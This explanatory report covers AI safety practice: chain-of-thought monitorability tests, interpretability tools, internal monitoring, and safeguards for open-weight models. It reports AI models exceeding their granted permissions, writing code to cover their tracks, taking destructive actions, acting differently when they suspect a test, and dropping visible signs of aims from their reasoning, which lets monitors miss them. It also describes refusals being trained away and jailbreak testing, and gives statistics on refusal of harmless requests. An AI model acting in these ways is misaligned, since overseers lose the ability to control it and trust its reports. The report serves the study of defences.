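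Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but described how these checks could miss it. If a model mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and got a lower reward each time, it might learn to stop mentioning the aim without otherwise changing its reasoning, so its monitorability score would not fall. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed this sort of evidence at perhaps 3%. Outsiders could not rule this out, partly because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons.

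A developer without a comparable team would probably not have noticed the mistake. Even Anthropic overlooked a similar error for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward system and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic already knew such mistakes could happen because it had found an earlier, smaller exposure in Opus 4.6.

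However, preventing the error is mainly an engineering job. A program can check whether the text that reaches a grader contains any reasoning, and a company that can train a competitive model has people who could write one. They need to know that the check matters, which they could learn from OpenAI's disclosure. Finding out how an error has affected a model is harder. To do this, OpenAI used monitorability tests that its researchers had developed over months, reran part of its training and designed new experiments.

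Checking graders also does not protect a developer from every source of unreliable reasoning. Redwood Research's reviewer thought training models on the outputs of earlier models might matter more than the accident, because a new model could inherit a habit of leaving things out. A developer that trains on another company's outputs would run the same risk without knowing how that company trained its model.

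### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The result depends on both models, since clear reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. They use three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt, for example by adding a hint that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model then chooses D more often, the monitor should be able to tell from its reasoning that the hint influenced it.
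- **Process tests** use problems that people can solve only by a few known methods. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those methods in its reasoning.
- **Outcome tests** use tasks in which the result shows whether the model misbehaved. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes every check, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should say so.

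The basic score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor flags by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that guesses at random gets half of each right and scores 0.25, while a perfect one scores 1.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model might have chosen D without the hint. In an example from the paper, the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, so the hint explains at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers given with the hint. A monitor that flags at least 71% of those answers gets the full detection score of 1, and a monitor that flags only half of them gets about 0.71.

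A company cannot work out from this score how many reviewers to hire. The two monitors in the staffing example would score 0.891 and 0.900 on the basic formula, although one needs about 104 reviewers and the other needs one. Guan and colleagues did not tune their monitors to a chosen false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. They reported informally that false alarms had not been a major problem with similar monitors inside OpenAI, but another developer would have to check this on its own products.

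OpenAI has made most of its test data public so that other developers can test their own models. The release, described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), includes code for calculating the monitorability score but leaves out tests that use private or restricted data. Its sample program uses simulated responses from the model and the monitor, and OpenAI does not maintain it as a working test system. A developer therefore needs engineers to connect its own models, run many samples for each question and keep the tests working.

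It also needs someone who can recognise a misleading result. During a large training run, OpenAI's researchers saw monitorability apparently fall on a test of whether a model deliberately gives wrong answers to seem less capable. When they read samples, many of the wrong answers turned out to be ordinary mistakes. Their original method had treated random variation as an effect of the prompt, then penalised the monitor for failing to explain it. The released code uses 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. A company using the old method could have concluded that its model was learning to hide its reasoning. Spotting the mistake took statistical skill and patient reading, which a good machine-learning team may have even if nobody on it specialises in safety.

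### What tests of open-weight models found

Guan and colleagues compared several OpenAI models with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. On tasks that did not require tools, the Kimi and DeepSeek models were about as monitorable as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, relative to the amount of reasoning each wrote. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 did better, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. OpenAI wrote the tests and used GPT-5 as the monitor, which might have favoured its own models. Still, the results provide no evidence that a developer needs a large safety team for its models to produce informative reasoning.

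The comparison is less informative about current open-weight models. It includes Kimi K2 Thinking, which is older than Kimi K3, and a small DeepSeek model built on Alibaba's Qwen3 rather than DeepSeek's flagship. It also excludes long tasks that involve using tools, where a monitor would be most useful.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of Qwen3 and Google's open-weight Gemma 4, found that a model's written reasoning can leave out influences on its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. Many researchers had expected the reasoning to be reliable in such cases, and high average scores could conceal the weakness. The study used questions that a model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without writing out its reasoning, and added or removed one fact at a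 time to see whether the answer changed. On a difficult medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

A model can need written reasoning for one part of a task and handle another part silently. For example, it might have to write out how it converts laboratory results into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the behaviour to be detected itself requires many consecutive reasoning steps, but they have not yet tested this. If they are right, a monitor could catch an agent planning complicated sabotage yet miss a bias in the same agent's hiring recommendations.

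Neither study tested Z.ai's GLM models. A developer can't safely assume that results from another company's model apply to its own, because training affects monitorability and each company trains its models differently.

### Which companies monitor their own use of models?

Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so internal monitoring may be their first chance to notice misbehaviour in real work. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index compares what companies disclose.

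| Company | Internal monitoring reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A working system that covers all standard internal coding agents and reads their reasoning |
| Anthropic | A commitment to collect records of all critical AI development and analyse them with AI, linked to a threshold for automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | A commitment to add safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, if it judges the risk of internal use unacceptable without them |
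| Meta | A commitment to assess catastrophic risks from internal use regularly, drawing on monitoring |
| Z.ai | No public plan; survey answers describe record-keeping, analysis of all internal use and live monitoring |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | No public plan found |

OpenAI's account is the most useful because it includes how many alerts the system raised, how much traffic it missed (less than 0.1%) and what the company changed as a result. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's commitments are weaker evidence of current practice because they cover what the companies will do under certain conditions. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that AI systems will do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and that these systems' growing ability to deceive could undermine that analysis.

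Z.ai's answers suggest that a company whose safety staff work mainly on products can run a fairly extensive monitoring system. Z.ai said it keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days, checks all of them for abnormal activity, and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious outputs as they appear. That last step could prevent some harm that OpenAI's review would find only afterwards. But Z.ai chose these answers from a list, and they do not show whether its monitor reads reasoning text, how much it misses, or how many false alarms it raises. Like monitors, control protocols, which are safeguards designed to hold even if a model is misaligned, need people who can test them.

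The other four companies may still monitor their models' reasoning, even though they have no public plan and did not answer the survey. Z.ai would have looked the same if it had not answered.

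## Can a developer use interpretability tools without its own researchers?

A developer without safety researchers can train a simple detector on a model's internal activity if it has clear examples of what it wants to detect. It can also download tools that specialists have built for many open-weight models. Using those tools to work out why a model behaved as it did is much harder, and specialists often disagree about the results.

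Developers want evidence from interpretability partly because other kinds of evidence are becoming less reliable. A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company uses interpretability research alongside monitoring, transcript reviews and outside testing.

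All of the tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, each layer outputs 4,096 numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word.

### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates whether an activation has one particular property, such as coming from a phone number. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

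p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The function σ, called a sigmoid, turns a total of 0 into a probability of 50% and a total of 3 into about 95%. Training sets only 4,097 numbers, which an ordinary computer can do quickly once the developer has collected the activations.

To train a probe, engineers gather examples that have the property and examples that don't, run them through the model, save the activations from one layer and fit the probe's weights to them. They usually try several layers and keep the best. A company that can train a language model has plenty of people who can do this.

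Validation is harder. Engineers need to test the probe on examples it has not seen, preferably from a different source. A deception probe trained on stories about liars may learn to detect fiction instead. It would then do well on more stories about liars but miss a coding agent's lies about its test results. A good test set would include stories about honest characters and lies outside fiction, plus enough ordinary traffic to estimate the false-alarm rate.

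Labeling examples can also be difficult. Almost anyone can label a phone number, but labeling an answer as deceptive requires establishing that the model had the correct information and misled the user anyway, which may take a separate research project.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the property its developer chose. A sparse autoencoder tries to break an activation down into many separate properties without using labels. It has an encoder, which converts the activation into a long list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and a decoder, which uses that list to rebuild the activation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, train both parts to minimise

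L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activation x and the rebuilt version x̂. The second is a sparsity penalty, where ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero features and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild activations accurately using thousands of features at once, and few of them would have a recognisable meaning.

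The penalty makes the description simpler but less complete. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this loss in tools that several developers had released. At one layer of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model, an autoencoder that used about 38 features at a time left 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and one that used about 76 left 19%. An analyst who finds no sign of deception among the features therefore can't rule out a sign of it in the unexplained part.

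Sparse autoencoders are also far larger than probes. For one layer with 4,096-number activations, an autoencoder with 65,536 features needs about 268 million weights in the encoder and the same number in the decoder. The total of 537 million is about 131,000 times the probe's parameter count. A full set for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B has about 19 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself.

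Training produces features without names, and any name analysts give them is a hypothesis. To name a feature, analysts can collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They can also compare two sets of text, such as toxic and harmless comments, and look for features that activate mainly on one set.

In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen team (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied why models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly and identified features that rose sharply during the loops. Amplifying these features caused repetition, and suppressing them reduced it. But the same features were also active when a user asked the model to repeat a question, or when it copied out the options in a multiple-choice test. Training the model to suppress them might have damaged its ability to repeat text when it should, so the team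 used a different method. A developer that relied on the label "endless repetition" could easily have trained the model to suppress them.

### Circuit tracing and activations in words

Circuit tracing is a method for studying how features combine to produce a particular output. It uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate part of the model's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

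1. Engineers train a transcoder for each of the model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately. The transcoder learns to predict a block's output from its input using only a few active features.
2. An analyst runs a prompt and holds the model's attention patterns fixed. These patterns control how information moves between tokens. As McDougall and colleagues explain, the direct connections between features then become linear, so software can calculate how much one feature contributed to another.
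3. The software draws a graph from the prompt through the features to the output and removes the weakest connections.
4. The analyst suppresses or amplifies a feature in the original model and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The graph explains one output for one prompt, and the analyst has to judge how far that explanation generalises. They also have to judge whether several similar features represent one concept, and whether a transcoder's poor approximation of its block has left out something important. Holding attention fixed makes the calculation manageable, but the graph then can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

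Newer methods put activations directly into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and writes an explanation of it. Anthropic gave this tool to a Claude model acting as an investigator and had it review transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged. The investigator looked for places where the monitored model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

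A developer could copy most of this procedure if it had a natural language autoencoder for its own model. The autoencoder's explanations are easier to read than a list of numbered features, but a fluent explanation may be wrong. In one simulated emotional-support conversation, the tool described the exchange as a graded evaluation even though neither side had mentioned graders. An analyst has to decide whether the model represented the conversation as a test or the explanation was false. A separately trained probe would help, as would changing the activation and observing what the model does.

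### Which tools can a developer download?

The largest public collection of interpretability tools is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Alibaba followed with Qwen-Scope in April 2026, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added a separate set for the chat versions of some Qwen3 models. Goodfire, an American interpretability company, has released tools for models from Meta and DeepSeek, which it describes in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* and *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

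| Collection | Models covered | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google's Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Sparse autoencoders for every layer |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Sparse autoencoders at three positions in a layer |
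| Goodfire's Llama tools | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Sparse autoencoders |
| Goodfire's R1 tools | DeepSeek R1 | Two sparse autoencoders, one general and one for mathematics |

Getting started takes very little expertise. A developer can load an autoencoder from Google's *Gemma Scope 2* with a few lines of code, using the instructions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring interpretability tools, hosts a Circuit Tracer, natural language autoencoders and a demonstration of Gemma Scope 2. A developer can also trace circuits on its own hardware with open-source code if someone has already trained transcoders for the model.

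Most companies could not build a collection this large. Google DeepMind said it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. The most ambitious tools, cross-layer transcoders, trace features through the whole network, and their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

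Any company that trains competitive models can afford a smaller set of autoencoders. Alibaba Cloud says the Qwen team trained its autoencoders on half a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a modern language model. For these companies, the harder part is finding people who can interpret the features.

### Why does a tool fit only one model?

A model's training begins with random numbers, so two models store the same information in different places. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both use activations of 4,096 numbers, but the 100th number in one has no relationship to the 100th in the other. A probe trained on Llama would run on Qwen's activations without an error, but its scores would be meaningless. Each layer also needs its own tools. Deng and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for every layer of every model they covered.

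Tools carry over better between versions of the same model. McDougall and colleagues built autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by starting with those they had trained on the base models and adjusting them using the chat models' responses. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that most features survive this change. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model could use the same shortcut, but it would have to check that the features still mean the same thing.

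Most of Qwen-Scope covers base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Only its autoencoders for Qwen3.5-27B were trained on a chat version. Behaviour such as refusing a request or recognising a test may develop or change during later training, so tools for a base model could miss the behaviour that concerns a safety team most. Outsiders would also struggle to reproduce the collection, because Alibaba trained it on private data and, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes, the Qwen team filtered out unusually large activations without specifying the threshold.

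New models quickly make a collection out of date. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* trained a new autoencoder for each of the 64 layers of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Together, the autoencoders have about 27 billion parameters. The training text was all code, so the features may be of little use for studying how the model treats a distressed user. None of the collections in the table covers Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so those companies would have to build their own tools or wait for someone else to build them.

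### Use outside the large laboratories

The best-documented commercial use is at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies built a filter that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The filter removes this personal data before the system processes the message further.

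Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B beside the main model as a "sidecar" that read the same messages. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Llama's middle layers, then trained probes on either the raw activations or the autoencoder's features. For privacy reasons, the training examples were artificial. The team tested the probes on more artificial messages, then on artificial messages formatted to look like real ones, and finally on real messages in English and Japanese.

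Probes that used the autoencoder's features generalized best from artificial to real messages. They scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines the share of personal data a detector finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. The same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire asked it directly to find the personal data. The probes cost a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and one five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, with similar accuracy.

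However, a conventional classifier did at least as well. Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, which matched the probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some situations, but it argues for probes because a company can cheaply add more of them to a sidecar it already runs, without affecting the existing ones.

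The result may not apply to other tasks either. Goodfire was surprised that the autoencoder helped, because earlier studies had usually found that it didn't. Goodfire's own tests on English-only data also showed no advantage. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, notes on an interview with two Goodfire employees, lists personal data among the things that classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes detect better.

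A company can put interpretability into a product by working with specialists instead of employing a full research team, as Rakuten did. But Rakuten's filter detects a property of the user's message, which a separate "sidecar" model can read as well as the main model can. The filter doesn't examine the main model, so Rakuten couldn't use it to find out whether that model was hiding something.

Alibaba's Qwen team has used interpretability on its own models, mostly to improve quality. It identified a feature linked to Chinese text and trained models to suppress it when they should be writing in another language. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B unexpectedly switched to Chinese in 0.22% of responses after this training, down from 0.81%. The larger Qwen3-8B improved less, from 0.96% to 0.66%. The team also built a toxicity detector by selecting a few features, without training a separate classifier.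 It worked well in English but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

In one of the team's experiments on safety training, the researchers looked for safety-related features that their existing examples did not activate, then wrote new examples that did. A model trained on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of the new ones reached 77.75% safety accuracy, compared with 71.75% for a model trained on 8,000 ordinary examples. All of that gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, with the refusal rate falling from 34.5% to 20.5%. The success rate of harmful requests rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. A developer that looked only at safety accuracy could wrongly conclude that the model had become harder to misuse.

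Alibaba did this work with its own researchers, so it is not an example of a company managing without them. Deng and colleagues leave the detection of deception and hidden objectives to future work. Neither Rakuten's filter nor the Qwen team's experiments are reported to have informed a decision to release, delay or withdraw a model, and there is no documented case here of a second-tier developer using interpretability that way.

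### How Anthropic uses internal evidence

Anthropic's assessments of its Mythos models show what specialists can add. In tests, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Judged by behaviour alone, such an action could be a mistake by a model that did not recognise the rule it was breaking. In the model's June 2026 system card, Anthropic said its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware the actions were transgressive as it took them. Although Anthropic still released the model, this finding changed the assessment of the behaviour, because explaining the rules more clearly might fix a misunderstanding but would probably do less to stop a model that already recognises the violation.

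*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, an essay about the Mythos Preview system card, describes an earlier case in which the model gave itself more permissions than it had been allowed and then wrote code to cover its tracks. A tool that translates activations into words described the code as "cleanup to avoid detection", an aim the model's chain of thought did not mention. The essay warns that such tools can invent explanations, but here the model's actions supported the tool's account.

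The same essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Mythos Preview's activations to make the model calmer, and harmful actions became more likely. Something like anxiety may have been discouraging those actions. A company that amplified a "calm" feature as a safety measure could therefore make its product more dangerous.

Evidence from inside a model does not always change a developer's assessment of it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's investigator found cases in which the model apparently recognised that it had made something up, or decided on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic judged that these findings resembled those from earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. That judgement required knowledge of the earlier models, which a company using the tools for the first time would not have. The activations came from an early version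 of Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had to assume that the findings still applied to the released version.

### Is interpretability worth the investment?

Specialists disagree about how useful these tools are, even within one team. In a March 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and said they would give them lower priority. That December the team shifted more broadly toward practical tasks, an approach known as "pragmatic" interpretability, and released Gemma Scope 2. All six researchers who wrote the Gemma Scope 2 paper had signed the March post, so they evidently still considered autoencoders useful for some research.

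Under the pragmatic approach, a developer with few specialists would start with a specific problem and the cheapest method that might solve it. If the company wants to detect personal data, it should compare a probe with a small fine-tuned classifier before paying anyone to train an autoencoder. A larger investment makes more sense when the company needs to know something it can't determine from its model's outputs, such as whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. The company would then need at least one person who can design experiments to check the tool's results.

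Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute raised a different objection to both interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring: "detection is not prevention". The institute advised Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as detection. The objection is strongest when a company has no way to respond to what it finds. Before investing in a probe for dangerous behaviour, a developer should decide what an alert will trigger and who can act on it.

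Detectors can also help prevent problems. Rakuten's filter removes personal data before the rest of the system can use it, and Alibaba used a feature it had found to train a model not to produce unwanted Chinese text. Training against a detector is riskier when the target is deception, for the same reason that penalising suspicious reasoning is. A developer that tries this should keep a second detector out of training and use it to check whether the behaviour has really gone.

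## What can developers of open-weight models adopt?

A developer that plans to publish its model's weights can remove dangerous material from the training data and test for the worst harm users could do with the finished model. It has to do both before release, because most of the protections that closed developers rely on stop working once people run their own copies. A team of ten safety engineers could probably manage a simple version of each, but only with help from the people who train the model.

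### What changes after release

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor use, block harmful requests, close accounts and withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies they already have.

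People who run their own copy of an open-weight model can switch off any separate filter. They can also train the model further, which can weaken its built-in refusals even if they only want to adapt it to ordinary work. Researchers have tried to make refusals more durable, but when other teams tested these methods, even the best failed after several hundred steps of further training. Thousands of modified models without their original safeguards are already in circulation.

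| Safeguard | What remains after release |
|---|---|
| Usage monitoring, identity checks and account bans | They work only on the developer's own service |
| Input and output filters | Anyone who runs a copy can leave them out |
| Withdrawing or replacing a model | Existing copies stay in use |
| Trained refusals | They stay in the weights until someone trains them away |
| Watermarks that identify a model | They stay in the weights, but common modifications can erase them |
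| Filtering of training data | The model still lacks the knowledge, but users can supply it |
| Worst-case testing | The developer has already used the result to decide whether to publish |

Safeguards that users can remove are still worth having. Most people who build ordinary products have no reason to disable them, and cloud providers can add their own filters. But these safeguards do little against someone determined to misuse the model.

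### How far behind are open-weight models?

The limits of open-weight safeguards matter more as the models become more capable. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to an index of overall ability from the research group Epoch AI. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

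Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report suggested a gap of about two months. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train on the questions, even by accident.

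Even a gap of ten months leaves little time to prepare. When a closed developer finds a dangerous ability in its newest model, it can restrict access while others strengthen their defences. Less than a year later, a model with the same ability may be available to download, and nobody will be able to restrict access to it. A report from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the newer GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates.

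### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns about a dangerous subject, there is less for a malicious user to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a team from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. They tried to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning fairly harmless biology facts related to the dangerous ones, rather than working with instructions for making weapons. They measured the result with a public multiple-choice test.

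Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which one of Meta's open-weight Llama models had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a second look.
2. A small language model read the flagged documents and estimated whether each one contained proxy knowledge or just ordinary biology. The filter removed those that scored above a set threshold.

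The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used both stages in the final phase of training, which let some useful biology back in.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the hardest version of the biology test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, they still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the protection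 from one of those methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

However, the filtered models could still use knowledge they lacked when it was supplied to them, and did well on the test when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, helped. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of computing. They expect the lack of good training text to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the public biology dataset and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to create.

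It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. The models in the study were weaker than others of their size, and the team never trained them to act as assistants. OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. The remaining text may have been enough for gpt-oss to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged.

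Filtering seems to work for specialised facts but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. It may also work poorly for cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. So the best-supported safeguard for open weights is strongest in biology, while much of the recent evidence of dangerous ability in these models concerns hacking.

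### Testing the worst case

Developers can badly underestimate the risk of an open-weight model if they test only the version they plan to release, because other people can remove its refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure what a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers made their own modified versions, which they did not release. They trained one to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They trained another to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and a third to solve hacking puzzles. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a strong training system and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch.

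OpenAI used its closed model o3 as an absolute standard for these versions, because it had already judged o3 to be below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. It also compared them with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, as examples of what people could already download.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or no improvement |
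| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others | Worse on every test where either model had any success |
| Compared with other open-weight models | About equal or slightly better on most tests | Not compared |

The hardest cybersecurity tests simulated attacks on whole networks, and every model failed them completely unless it received hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified gpt-oss did not reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This finding contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

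OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training or tools, so the comparison was uneven. Those models might have done better with them, which would make gpt-oss look like even less of an advance. The larger problem is that a real attacker might find a better method than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not test whether putting the filtered biology text back would help.

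They also warn against judging a model only by how much risk it adds to what is already available. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of developers could reach a very dangerous level without any single release looking like a major step. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with its rivals' models.

### Could ten safety engineers repeat this work?

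Ten people wrote *Deep Ignorance*, although only two led the work and three were mainly advisers. The team released its code, so another developer would not have to design the filter from scratch. The complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and the main classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train one of the models. Filtering 15 trillion tokens this way would take about 41 days on the same processors if the running time grew in proportion to the text. A company that trains competitive models could afford that. The computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a larger model.

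Adapting the filter would take more work than running it. A developer in China would need it to recognise dangerous material in Chinese as well as English, and Casper and colleagues list filtering across languages as an unsolved problem. To cover subjects other than biology, the developer would need examples labelled by experts. It would also need to check that the filter hadn't removed too much useful science, which might only become clear after a long training run.

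The main organisational obstacle to filtering training data is timing, because it has to happen before the most expensive part of training, when a safety team that works mainly on products may not be involved. Ten engineers can't add filtering to a finished model, and they would need the authority to change the training team's data. A company that adapts another developer's open-weight model can't filter the data that model was originally trained on.

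OpenAI's worst-case test would be harder to repeat in full. The paper has five authors, and eight colleagues helped with training, tests or outside feedback. They had OpenAI's reinforcement learning system and data from its earlier research projects. For one new biology test, specialists with doctorates wrote questions based on procedures they had used in their own labs, and 12 experts answered them to provide a human baseline. The million-dollar budget is the imagined attacker's, so OpenAI may have spent more or less.

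A simpler test is realistic because any company that trains a reasoning model already has engineers who can train it further. They could make an internal version that doesn't refuse requests, give it ordinary tools and run it on public tests alongside the strongest models people can download. This would give the company a minimum estimate of the risk, which is much more informative than testing only the version that refuses. It would not show how much more capable a well-funded specialist could make the model.

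The company must also decide in advance what result would stop the release. Otherwise, the engineers could run a good test and have no agreed way to act on the result. OpenAI had a written risk level and had already assessed a model against it. Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety frameworks of their own, so outsiders can't tell what they would do if a test went badly.

### What developers disclose and what outsiders find

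In October 2025 Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models. Six mentioned some form of safety-related data selection, but only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone deliberately modifies the model. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 had one to three sentences on selecting safe data. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard the researchers looked for. Companies may do work they don't report, and Alibaba has separately released guard models for others to use with Qwen.

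Z.ai reported strong coding results for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, but published none for cyber ability, resistance to attacks on agents, or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran those tests itself.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, and well-known jailbreaks did not help much. None of the public attacks CAISI tried could hijack the model when it worked as an agent with emails and documents. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, where the requests did not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to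 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The results may differ because of how the two organisations worded their requests, since GLM-5.2 seems to respond more to open signs of bad intent than to what its help would make possible.

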